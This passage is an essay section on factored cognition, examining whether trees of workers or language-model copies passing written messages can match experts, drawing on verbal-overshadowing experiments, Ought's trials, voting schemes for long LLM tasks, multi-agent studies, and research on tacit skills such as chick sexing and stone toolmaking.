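In one test, a model was given 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and was asked whether a new string followed them too. People often do this well without being able to state the rules. Guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 87.5 per cent when it answered immediately and 64.4 per cent when it reasoned first. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasoned before answering, scored 57.7 per cent on a sample where GPT-4o's immediate answers scored 94 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet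 scored about equally badly with and without reasoning.

In a version of the face experiment, a model saw a photograph and had to find another picture of the same person among five that all fitted the same description. All six models did worse when they reasoned in words, although for one the difference could have been due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64 to 51 per cent.

The third task is closest to the Dreyfuses' gear rule. A model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with corrections after every guess. One feature predicted the label for eight vehicles, and the other two were exceptions. Each vehicle also had its own number plate, so the model could memorize the answers. GPT-4o took about three rounds to learn all ten when it answered immediately and more than twelve when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it often never learned them all, and its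 average stuck at eight out of ten, which is what the simple rule gets right. When Liu and colleagues firmly told it to match the number plates, it did as well with reasoning as without, so the trouble came from what the model reasoned about, not from the writing itself.

Reasoning did not consistently hurt performance on the other three tasks. It greatly improved GPT-4o's ability to spot contradictions, which people in the original study had found harder after trying to explain them. It usually helped models choose the best of four flats from a long list of features, probably because a model can look back at the list while a person has to remember it. It did not significantly affect how well models judged when tilted glasses would spill.

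These models are now old, and it isn't clear that anyone has repeated the six tasks on the models of 2025 and 2026. Related work on newer models is mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extra thinking helped on questions about what somebody meant when the literal reading was wrong. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on questions about what other people know or believe, longer reasoning went with more failures, and that limiting the length helped. The improvement from limiting length is stronger evidence than the correlation, since a model may reason for longer because a question is hard.

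The harm from overlong reasoning may have nothing to do with words distorting a skill, however. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews one explanation, that each step may introduce an error and the errors accumulate, and proposes another based on the limits of a model's attention. Either could cause failures on arithmetic as easily as on recognizing faces. To show something like verbal overshadowing, a researcher would have to find that written reasoning is especially harmful on tasks that are hard to put into words, as the 2024 experiments did.

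These findings matter to factored cognition because the models in a tree work together only through writing. If a model recognises a pattern better when it answers immediately, splitting the job into written steps may lose some of that skill. Splitting can also make the questions worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model that delegates work did worse when it thought first. In some, it formed a strong guess and asked a search tool to confirm it, whereas without the thinking it sent a neutral question and got the right answer in one attempt.

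### Who would be harmed in a tree

An expert who only gives a verdict, like the baker who presses the dough and says it's ready, has nothing to describe, so the research gives no reason to expect harm. If the tree also includes a question about her reasons, it should come after the verdict, because the largest effect in the replications came when people described the robber and then had to recognise him straight away. Ought wants a record of the reasoning that other people can check, but a worker who has to write her reasons first may give a worse verdict. This would apply mainly to judgements like the baker's. The meta-analysis suggests that a worker solving a reasoning problem is more likely to gain from explaining it.

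When the tree uses only the expert's description, temporary harm to the expert's skill hardly matters. Ought's workers leave after fifteen minutes anyway, and a fresh copy of a model would have no memory of having described anything. The risk is that the description misleads the reader. She has never seen the robber, so she can't check the words against her own memory or tell what they leave out.

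We can learn little about this reader from the overshadowing experiments, which tested the people who wrote the descriptions. Testing both would be fairly easy. Researchers could have professional and self-taught tasters try a wine and later pick it out from several others. Some would only choose, some would describe the wine and choose immediately, and some would describe it and wait twenty minutes before choosing. Researchers would leave the original wine out of some sets to show whether describing makes people more cautious or makes them forget.

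A second taster, who had not tried the original, would then read each description and choose from the same glasses. If the readers did well with descriptions from writers who had chosen badly, the descriptions were accurate and describing had changed how the writers tasted. If the readers chose the same wrong glass as the writers, the descriptions were inaccurate. If the readers chose wrongly but didn't agree on a glass, the researchers could let them send the writer one more question. An improvement would suggest that the writer had known something she hadn't thought to say.

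Researchers could run a similar test on language models. They could give one current model the 2024 tasks with and without written reasoning, then give the reasoning to a fresh copy and ask it for an answer. If the fresh copy did worse than the model did without reasoning, a tree of copies would be passing the error on.

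## Can many people following rules match one expert?

In a question tree, many people each apply a small part of what an expert has written down. The Dreyfuses thought that learners who depend on rules never get past competence, so they would expect a tree of beginners to level off there, however large it grew. Advocates of factored cognition expect it to keep improving as it grows. In 2018, Ought began testing people on split-up work, and researchers have since run much larger trials with language models.

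### Ten minutes each

In a trial called Relay, players took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next person, who had not seen the earlier work. Players did not have to split the problem into subquestions. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem.

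Ought counted 98 sign-ups, 281 attempts on 40 problems, and about 47 hours of work. The players solved four problems. A later account of the same trial gives 103 players and 48 hours.

Four out of 40 is a low score, but 47 hours spread over 40 problems allowed only about 70 minutes each, or seven turns. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts, so a lone player might have run out of time on some of them too. Another problem counted as a failure because, after 13 attempts, the answer was off by about a hundred-millionth.

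The longest chain's failure is harder to excuse. Forty-one players spent nearly seven hours in total on a program to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighboring digits differ by one, such as 9876543210. The program marked each digit true or false to show whether it had appeared. One line wrongly set the first digit's mark to false, so the program would have rejected 9876543210, where the 9 appears only at the start. That line was still there when the last player finished. Someone who understood the whole program could have found the mistake by testing it on that number, but each player had only ten minutes to read the program and the notes.

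One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that took the entire turn to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A stranger can do such a job without knowing what it is for, just as they can answer "What is 300 × 5019?"

Relay doesn't show how much of the failure came from splitting the work. Some players could not have solved the problems alone, and Ought did not compare the chains with people who worked alone under the same conditions. Players also needed several turns to learn that they helped more by making the next person's work easier than by rushing ahead.

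### Reading a text that nobody sees whole

Ought tested question trees with an app called Mosaic. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people met online for seven one-hour sessions. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each workspace. The groups needed at least one to two hours for questions that take one person five to ten minutes, so they finished only a few. Andreas Stuhlmüller thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. He was reluctant to conclude anything yet, but said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

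The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, and could presumably have answered the questions alone. The sessions therefore measured what is lost by splitting up a task, but could not show whether a tree can do something that none of its members can.

Ought changed its methods as a result. The 90-second limit had made people frantic, so it preferred to limit how many characters each person could read and write. It also introduced "oracles", people with the full background who answer the subquestions that everyone agrees a tree of people could handle, leaving the others more time for the doubtful ones. In 2019 it moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the checking of experts' work.

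Ought (2020) reports a trial in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert chose quotations that counted against each step. The judges, who had not seen the review, estimated how likely their step was to hold. If they rejected any step, Ought counted the whole claim as false.

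Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full argument and the most favourable way of combining the judges' estimates, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. It was right on 69 per cent of claims, compared with 51 per cent for calling every claim false. Other ways of combining the estimates were right on as few as 55 per cent, and Ought chose the best one after seeing the results.

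One review shows what the quotations could not convey. It described a woman who deals with an old racist at work, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new novel spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph suggests that the critic admired the film, but no single sentence in it says much about the film's quality. Polanyi would have said that a reader relies on the sentences together, as we rely on features to recognise a face. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better. Yet the review was only about a page long, so anyone who could read all of it would have had no trouble telling what the critic thought.

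Ought did not draw a firm conclusion, for several reasons. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, knowing what the trial was for. Arguments with two layers did little better than arguments with one, even though some of their judges saw more text. Some people also judged several steps of the same argument, which may have told them more than Ought intended.

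### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves. Each side moved about once every two days. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. Later computer analysis showed that his opponents could still have drawn after their 50th move.

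Much of the crowd's good play came from a few strong players. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters three years earlier, so the organisers recruited four teenage chess stars to recommend moves. One of them, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, found the surprising queen move that opened up the game on the tenth turn. Voters then followed her recommendation on every move up to the 50th. On the 18th, the other three advisers all preferred a different move, but hers, which had come from the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, still won by 43 per cent to 35.

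Krush also kept a written tree of the moves people had suggested on the game's bulletin board, together with the replies that refuted them. The tree let dozens of amateurs, many using chess programs, add to each other's analysis without repeating it. The team probably played better than any of its four advisers could have played alone, so the game is good evidence that people can combine chess expertise in writing. But Krush stayed for all four months, and nobody had to understand the whole position in fifteen minutes.

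Krush's influence also hurt the team on the 54th move, when she recommended a pawn advance that lost the game. Another adviser had suggested a queen move that would have held the draw, but most voters followed Krush. They could follow good advice, but they couldn't tell when it had become bad.

Chess players know in advance what counts as winning, but in many projects people discover partway through that their plan was wrong. In 2017 Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine published a study of six teams, 22 online workers in all, who were building web software. Each team had a workflow that fixed in advance who would do what and in what order. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from adapting when the work turned out differently than expected. The researchers suggested that this might be a basic limit on crowd work that relies on fixed plans.

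Ought's tree is more flexible, because a worker can choose her next subquestion after reading the last answer. But a worker near the bottom who realises the whole approach is wrong can only say so in her reply, and the person above her may not see why it matters.

### Errors and votes

A long chain of work can easily fail even when every worker is good. If a task has 100 steps and each worker gets a step right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

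Voting helps a great deal. If three people do each step independently and the majority decides, the chance of a right answer at each step is

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

The chance of getting all 100 steps right then rises to about 97 per cent, for three times the labour. A tree doesn't get this benefit just by having many workers. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the workers below a question normally do different parts of it, so no two of them do the same step.

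The calculation also assumes that the workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose one step is a yes-or-no question that takes a radiologist's skill to answer, and each untrained worker has a 30 per cent chance of getting it right because the wrong answer looks more natural. Adding workers then makes the group less accurate, since a majority of three is right 22 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven only 8 per cent.

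Ought's judges had a milder version of this problem. They tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50 per cent even for false claims. The rule that worked best more or less let the most sceptical judge decide each step, because the majority was too trusting.

### A million steps without a mistake

Language models make small slips on long tasks too. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested them on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models given an explicit rule for every move still went wrong as the list of moves got longer. The pattern was consistent with small random errors building up, which suggests that the models had not simply failed to reason.

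Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier attempts with a single model had mostly failed beyond five or six disks. Their system worked like this:

1. A copy of the model received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned one move and the position that followed from it.
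2. Other copies did the same step, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
3. The system threw away any reply that was very long or in the wrong format, because such replies often came from a copy that had become confused.
4. The winning position went to the copies working on the next move.

If each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, then an answer that needs a lead of k votes will be right with probability

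pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each copy is right 99 per cent of the time, the million-move task would succeed about 34 per cent of the time with a lead of three and about 99 per cent of the time with a lead of four. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that made roughly one mistake in a thousand steps, so a lead of three was enough.

The copies rarely made errors on the same step. When the model did a sample of 10,000 steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, the copies did share some errors, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

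The result shows that a very large number of unreliable workers can carry out a procedure perfectly. The copies did not have to find the procedure, because Meyerson and colleagues deliberately put the strategy in every copy's instructions, to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one. The researchers also acknowledged that a computer program could solve the puzzle. Their method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, a condition the untrained radiologists did not meet. They reported promising early results from a version in which the copies worked out for themselves how to split up long multiplications, though schools already teach long multiplication as a written procedure.

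EleutherAI, a research group, had earlier found a similar difference with GPT-3, a much weaker model. When GPT-3 wrote out the steps of sums with nested brackets, its accuracy rose from 15 to 66 per cent on the simplest ones and from 1.6 to 17 per cent on the most deeply nested. On multiple-choice word problems, examples with worked steps left its accuracy at about one in five, no better than guessing. To solve a word problem, the model first had to work out which sums to do, and explanations of how to do that were often missing from the worked steps.

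John Searle's Chinese room (1980), which Yudkowsky compared to a question tree, is a thought experiment about whether following rules can amount to understanding. Searle thought it couldn't, because the man in the room uses a rulebook to produce fluent Chinese replies without understanding Chinese. A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply think the system would then be inside the man, and could understand Chinese even though he didn't. This debate doesn't settle whether a tree can match an expert's answers, because both sides assume a rulebook that produces good replies, and the Dreyfuses doubted that anyone could write such a rulebook.

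### Agents that share a job

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single language-model agents (models that take actions and use tools) with groups of agents that divide up a task. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, keeping the tools and computing budget the same for one agent as for a group. On financial analysis, agents working under a coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent. On planning in a game, where each step limits the next, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The groups had to use part of their budget on messages, and each message left out some of what its sender knew.

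Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to improve results less when a single agent could already do much of the job, and that groups with nobody checking the work multiplied errors far more than groups with a coordinator. Their statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so these are rough tendencies.

*MiroFlow* (2026) gives an example of a group losing information. Its agents generally did better as a group, but a single agent did better on a benchmark whose tasks mostly depend on a sequence of steps. In one case, an agent misread a low-resolution image and passed its wrong conclusion to the next agent, which accepted the conclusion without having the image. A single agent could have looked at the image again. Similarly, a baker who only has someone else's description of the dough can't check the dough itself.

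Mistakes that look like good answers seem to be the most dangerous. *OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far errors spread along a chain of agents. Tool faults did not spread, but errors in meaning spread an average of 0.93 steps in a chain of three agents and 4.67 steps in a chain of seven. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of a tax task, had a similar result. Agents coped with delays and broken tools however finely the researchers split the work, but a false record in the correct format made every arrangement do worse. The bug in Relay also looked like an ordinary line of code.

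*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why studies disagree about splitting work. A single agent may do worse as its record of the task gets longer, while a group loses something at every handover between agents. In the model, splitting a long enough task works better if the total harm from a long record is greater than the loss from a handover, and never works better if the harm is smaller. The model is useful for agents that get confused by long records, but it leaves out people like the algebra student, who got better the longer she worked with the book.

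The most encouraging recent result for factored cognition comes from Zhang and Khattab's *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, which tested GPT-5.2 on problems made of many connected parts. Models can usually solve each part separately but not all of them together. GPT-5.2 by itself solved 38.7 per cent of the problems. When it could write code and send parts of a problem to copies of itself, it solved 50.6 per cent. But in mathematics, its score fell from 26 to 5.6 per cent when it used copies. It often tried every possibility until it ran out of time, and it rarely checked what the copies sent back.

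The researchers had another AI system read the records of these attempts and write advice. The advice explained how the problems were built, worked through an invented example, and warned against trying every possibility. With it, GPT-5.2 and its copies solved 65.6 per cent. Similar advice didn't help GPT-5.2 when it worked alone. The advice improved how GPT-5.2 and its copies split problems, although Rafael Harth had doubted that workers with fifteen minutes each could get better at this.

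The gain may be smaller elsewhere because the advice came from failures on the same set of problems, Zhang and Khattab were testing their own method, and the model could already solve the parts.

### A direct test

None of these trials compared beginners with an expert on a task that the beginners could not do alone. Chess would be an inexpensive place to start, and the Dreyfuses took many of their examples from it. Researchers could take positions in which grandmasters usually find the best move, and give them to trees of people who know the rules and little else. They would allow no computer help and increase the total labour from ten hours to a hundred and then a thousand. To show what the tree adds, they would also need to test a single beginner with a whole day to think and a group of beginners who vote without exchanging messages. The Dreyfuses' prediction would be right about chess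 if the tree's results stopped improving at the level of a club player, and wrong if they kept rising towards the grandmaster's.

Chess is the easiest case for a tree, so the researchers should repeat the test with something like chest X-rays whose diagnoses later tests have confirmed. A radiologist could act as one of Ought's oracles, answering one subquestion in each run, such as whether a shadow looks like a scar, while beginners did everything else. If the tree then did well, that judgement would be the expertise the beginners were missing. If it did well only when she chose the subquestions, they would lack her sense of what to ask.

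Language models are harder to test because they have already read a great deal about chess and radiology. Researchers could invent a new game and train one copy of a model by having it play thousands of games. They could then give a tree of untrained copies only the rules and the written records of those games. If the tree played as well as the trained copy, it would have rebuilt the skill from the records without practice.

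## What examples and apprenticeship teach that rules leave out

Someone who can't state the rule behind her judgements can still show which cases fit it. Suppose a radiologist sorts 200 chest X-rays into those with a scar and those without, and writes no explanation. A student who studies the two piles may work out what separates them, and so learn something she never put into words.

A student can learn a lot from X-rays sorted into those that show scarring and those that don't. Suppose he can think of 1,000 rules that might separate the two piles, and each new X-ray rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. After ten X-rays about one wrong rule is left, and after twenty there is almost certainly none. But this works only if the right rule is among those he can think of. If he can't yet tell a scar from a rib, he may settle on a wrong rule that happens to fit. For example, if most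 of the scarred patients went to one hospital, he may learn to recognise that hospital's X-ray machine.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Hatcheries that supply egg farms want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, but a rooster's comb appears only after about a month. Professional chick sexers can tell males from females on the first day. They gently press open the vent at the chick's rear end, look for less than a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy. Horsey (2002) writes in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

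Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested whether anyone could put the skill of sexing chicks into words. Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied vision, had looked at published pictures of chicks' genital bumps on and off for almost twenty years without seeing how the sexes differed. He and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the male's bump bulges outwards, while the female's is flat or curves inwards. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference and he agreed.

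They then gave 18 of the pictures, half of them male, to 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Half of these novices next spent about a minute reading a single sheet that explained how to find the bump and what shape to look for, with two sketches for each sex. Their score rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. The others tried again without the sheet, and their score fell slightly. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72 per cent on the same pictures. After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to misjudge the same pictures as the professionals.

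These results don't show that a minute of reading can replace 24 years of practice. The pictures came from an old article about rare and difficult types, and the professionals never missed the most common ones. They normally work with live birds and can press the bump to see how its shape changes. The sheet also didn't teach anyone how to hold a chick.

The remaining gap in accuracy also matters a great deal to a hatchery. Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that the instructed novices would get about 90 per cent right if each type appeared in the pictures as often as it does in real flocks. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer who got 90 per cent right would owe the hatchery $26 for every thousand chicks, and would need slightly more than 97 per cent to earn anything.

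The professional chick sexers said they had reached 95 per cent accuracy in two or three months but had needed two to six years to reach their best. Biederman and Shiffrar thought the sexers spent most of those years learning extremely rare types, where the usual difference in shape isn't visible and the sexer has to remember the type itself. They suggested that an album of rare cases could speed this up but did not test one. None of the professionals remembered seeing a diagram in training. They had sorted live birds while an expert checked their work.

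Chick sexing is a poor example of a skill that can't be put into words. The main rule fits on a page, and the rest of the skill appears to be knowing many cases and being practiced at handling the chicks. It helped that Biederman and Shiffrar asked Carlson where he looked rather than how he decided. Some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but these words are little use to someone who doesn't know which part of the picture they refer to.

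A question tree could use the same method if its messages included pictures. One worker would ask the expert to mark them, and others would compare the marked parts. Someone would still have to notice the outlines. Biederman was unusually well prepared to do that because he was developing a theory that people recognise objects largely by features such as whether an edge curves in or out.

### Studying solved problems

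A teacher can show how she solved one problem without trying to say how to solve problems in general. A worked example shows a problem with its full solution, such as 3x + 5 = 20, then 3x = 15, then x = 5. The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples* describes the usual experiment, in which some students alternate between studying solved problems and solving similar ones, while others only solve problems, and then everyone takes a test.

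*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies of students from primary school to university. Worked examples improved results by an average of 0.48 standard deviations, which would put the average student who had them ahead of about 68 per cent of those who didn't.

The usual explanation comes from the educational psychologist John Sweller, who thought that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, limits learning. A beginner solving an equation has to compare what she has with what she wants, choose a step that brings the two closer, and remember what is left to do. She may get the answer but have no attention to spare to notice that this equation resembles the last one. A worked example shows her the steps, so she can attend to the pattern.

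If worked examples help by freeing up memory, extra tasks could cancel the benefit. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when researchers also prompted students to explain the solutions to themselves, perhaps because explaining used up that memory. But explanation seems to help when the solution contains an error. According to *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025), students learned more from such solutions when they got an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Without that help, a beginner who doesn't know the right method may not see what the error is.

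The advantage reverses as learners improve, as Kalyuga (2007) described in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, covering 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Learners who knew little did better with more support, by about half a standard deviation, while those who knew more did better with less, by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Someone who already knows a procedure has to use attention to match each printed step to what she would have done anyway.

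The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" in these studies means knowledge of a particular task, not professional expertise. A student who has solved a few dozen equations might count as advanced, so the reversal tells us little about radiologists. It does mean that the best message depends on how much its reader knows, which is awkward in a tree, where the sender doesn't know who will read it. If Ought's workers are all beginners at the specialist parts of a problem, including a solved example will usually help.

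The algebra exercise shows what a well-chosen example could add. If subtracting any member of a collection of whole numbers from any other gives another member, as with the multiples of three, then every member is a multiple of the smallest positive one. A standard proof of this uses the same remainder argument as the exercise. A worker who had just read it would probably think of trying the smallest step in the subgroup, and so would reach the student's suspicion without the weeks of work.

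But somebody has to choose that proof out of hundreds, and seeing that the two problems are alike is much of the student's skill. A large tree of workers could avoid the choice by having a different worker find the main idea in each solved problem and others try every idea on the exercise. This would waste most of the labour, but advocates of factored cognition accept that.

### Passing on a blow to a stone

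A finished object may not show how its maker produced it. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) had 184 people learn to make sharp flakes by striking a lump of flint with another stone, as our ancestors did 2.5 million years ago. People learned in chains, each started by a trained experimenter. Each person had five minutes to learn from the one before, then made as many good flakes as possible, and then taught the next person. Every learner had stones to practise with, but the chains differed in what else the learners got.

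| What the learner got | Usable flakes per 100 blows, first learner in the chain |
|---|---|
| Only the tutor's finished flakes | 3 |
| A view of the tutor at work | 4 |
| Also a tutor who could slow down, turn to give a clear view and adjust the learner's grip | 6 |
| Also gestures | 7 |
| Also speech | 10 |

Watching alone gave no clear gain over examining the flakes. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the blow is too quick for an observer to see exactly where it lands and at what angle. They think speech helped because labels such as "platform angle", the angle of the edge the learner strikes, divide the task into parts and give the learner something to pass on.

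By the fifth person, the gains had disappeared and all the chains were performing at about the same low level. People said less as the chain went on, and less of what they said was correct. Advice about the angle disappeared quickly, while advice to strike near the edge survived longer. Morgan and colleagues expected that practice between lessons would have preserved more.

A tree could avoid this loss. Each person in a chain taught from what they remembered of five minutes' learning, but a worker with a pointer can pass on the original lesson unchanged. The pointer doesn't help with the other cause, which is that even the first learner gained only modest skill from five minutes with the original lesson.

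The speech result also needs care, because the tutors who could speak could also gesture and demonstrate. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, added a group whose tutor could only speak. Its 23 members did no better than people with no instruction, and worse than people who learned from gestures. Adding speech to gestures made no significant difference. Morgan and colleagues, by contrast, found strong evidence that speech added something, but Cataldo and colleagues had only 11 people in the group taught with both speech and gestures, and used only one tutor.

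A learner can reread a text and study its drawings, which speech doesn't allow. Still, the experiment suggests that words without a demonstration may be nearly useless to a beginner working with stone.

Some products do reveal how their makers worked. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* discusses an experiment in which people learned to make better paper planes without seeing anyone fold one, and points out that the fold marks are visible on the paper. A solved equation resembles the plane more than the flake because all its steps are on the page.

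### Apprenticeship

*Situated Learning* (1991), by Jean Lave, an anthropologist, and Etienne Wenger, describes how tailors in Liberia learned their trade. An apprentice began with finishing jobs such as sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then sewed garments together, and only later learned to cut the cloth. He did useful work from the start, and his early mistakes were easy to fix, since a bad hem can be unpicked but badly cut cloth is wasted. By the time he cut a pair of trousers, he knew from sewing how the pieces had to fit.

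The tailors did little formal teaching. Lave and Wenger thought people learn mainly by taking a small but real part in what a community does and gradually taking a larger one. They contrasted the tailors with apprentice butchers in American supermarkets, some of whom spent their time wrapping meat where they could not watch the experienced men cut it.

In 1989 the cognitive scientist Allan Collins (not the sociologist Harry Collins), John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed teaching reading, writing and mathematics in schools through "cognitive apprenticeship", a method similar to craft apprenticeship. Pupils can't watch a mathematician think the way a tailor's apprentice can watch someone sew, so the teacher has to make the thinking visible. One of their examples was Alan Schoenfeld, who invited his students to bring him difficult problems and tried to solve them in front of the class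 without preparation. The students saw him start badly and abandon an idea, which a printed solution leaves out.

Dividing apprenticeship into steps helps to show which parts written messages could replace. Lave and Wenger would object to reducing it this way, since they thought much of apprenticeship consisted of becoming a member of the trade.

| Step | Does it need shared presence? | Does it need repeated practice? |
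|---|---|---|
| Watching someone skilled | Often not, if a recording shows enough. Yes, if the learner has to feel or smell the material | The learner needs several cases |
| Trying under supervision | Yes, for handwork where someone may have to guide a hand or stop a dangerous mistake. No, for written work | Yes |
| Correction | The teacher has to see the attempt, but a learner can send written work | Yes, because a correction helps only if the learner tries again |
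| Working alone | No | Yes, more than any other step |

Presence matters most for handwork, so a Japanese software developer designing a bread machine apprenticed herself to a hotel baker. For intellectual work, almost everything could be taught by post. A question tree has difficulty teaching through correction, because a worker who leaves after fifteen minutes never tries again after being corrected. The next worker makes the same mistake unless someone has written down a correction that also covers his case.

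### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far beginners could get in a physical laboratory without a teacher. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on tasks such as keeping cells alive and growing. They had a full set of equipment and a stated goal for each task, but no procedure or list of materials. All of them could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

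The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had expected about 40 per cent to succeed with models and 19 per cent without, and the trial was too small to show much about a difference at such low rates. When they later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would make the models slightly harmful, to 2.62 times, which would make them very useful.

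There were signs that the models helped somewhat. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant.

Hong and colleagues had assumed that growing cells would be hard without a mentor, because it depends on judging the cells' health by eye and on habits that prevent contamination. More than half of the people without models managed it anyway. So a beginner with eight weeks, unlimited attempts and the internet can learn at least some skills that laboratories usually pass on in person.

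Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey this sort of skill better than text. That fits the toolmaking experiments, but it is an interpretation of survey responses. They also think beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. For one task, models often recommended the wrong materials. People who used them asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

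These participants had a much easier task than a worker in a question tree, since they could ask follow-up questions for eight weeks and try out the answers. The models available in 2026 are stronger than those in the trial, so the result doesn't show what current models can do. The trial also had no group with a human teacher, so it can't show how much an apprenticeship would have added.

### Examples behind a pointer

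A pointer can give a worker access to any number of examples, but if she spends a minute on each X-ray, she sees about fifteen before she leaves. A chick sexer, by comparison, sees about a million birds a year. The tree of workers may have access to as many cases as an expert has seen, but none of the workers has learned from them.

Workers could use the cases without learning from them. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and a new one arrives. Each worker sees the new X-ray beside two old ones and says which of the old ones it resembles more. The old X-rays they choose go on to another round. After ten rounds and 999 comparisons, one is left, and its diagnosis becomes the tree's answer. This is close to what the Dreyfuses thought an expert does when a situation reminds her of an earlier one. Even with the 100,000 types of position that a chess master is supposed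 to know, the method would need only 17 rounds.

Judging new cases by comparing them with a collection of examples works only if untrained people see the resemblances that matter. The novices in the chick experiment probably would not have, at first. Many seem to have assumed that a prominent bump meant a male, so they misclassified females with large bumps. The sheet's instructions on where to look and what shape counted corrected this. A rule for what to compare, together with an album for the rare types, might therefore work much better than either alone, though Biederman and Shiffrar tested only the sheet. Comparison also fails when a case resembles nothing in the collection, and a worker comparing two pictures may not be able to tell when that is so.

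### Examples and instructions for language models

A language model can read hundreds of examples at once, so the fifteen-minute limit applies to it only loosely. But each new copy starts without those examples, so designers must either give every copy the whole collection or turn it into instructions. Which works better depends partly on what the model has already learned.

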